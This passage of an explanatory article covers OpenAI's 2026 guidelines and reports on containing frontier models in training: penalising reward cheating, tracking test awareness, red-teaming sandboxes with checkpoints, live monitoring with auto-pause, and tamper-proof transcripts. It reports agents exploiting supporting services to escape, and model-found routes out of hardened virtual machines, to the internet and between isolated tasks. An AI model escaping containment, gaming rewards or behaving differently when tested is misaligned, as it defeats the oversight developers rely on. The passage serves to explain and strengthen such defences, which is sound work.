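- For alignment training, developers should clean up tasks that reward cheating and penalise attempts to hack the test environment. They should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set thresholds that block a run.
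- For containment, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and outer perimeter, using checkpoints (saved versions of the model) from frontier training runs. They should also attack every service that the model could touch during training, such as an internet cache.
- For monitoring, a live system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, alert someone on call and automatically pause a run before it leads to harm.

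Developers should also store transcripts so that nobody can alter them. The Chinese outlet IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that several senior managers would review each safety case, and any one of them could veto the run.

The containment guidelines address the weakness that the July agents exploited by including supporting services in the boundary. But the evidence they require comes from attempted break-ins, and as Anderson warned about tiger teams, a failed attack doesn't prove that a system is secure. Using the latest checkpoints makes the test harder to pass, but further training may produce a model that finds a route the tested checkpoints missed. Developers also need a complete list of the services that a model can reach.

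The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so a developer would need a separate argument for an agent that employees or customers use.

### Containment after the September pause

OpenAI followed the proposal on 23 October with *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which describes offline training environments, several layers of isolation and test attacks by its strongest models. The models' findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and communication between tasks that were meant to be isolated. It is better for a developer to find such routes in its own tests than during a training run, but the findings show how many can remain in an environment that its engineers have already hardened.

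OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, concludes that developers should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. The company now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and says it has introduced safety cases. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research workloads, OpenAI can also halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

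By December, OpenAI's leaders were proposing that every company demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models exceed an agreed capability limit. According to InfoCom, they left open how anyone would enforce that limit and what role governments might have.
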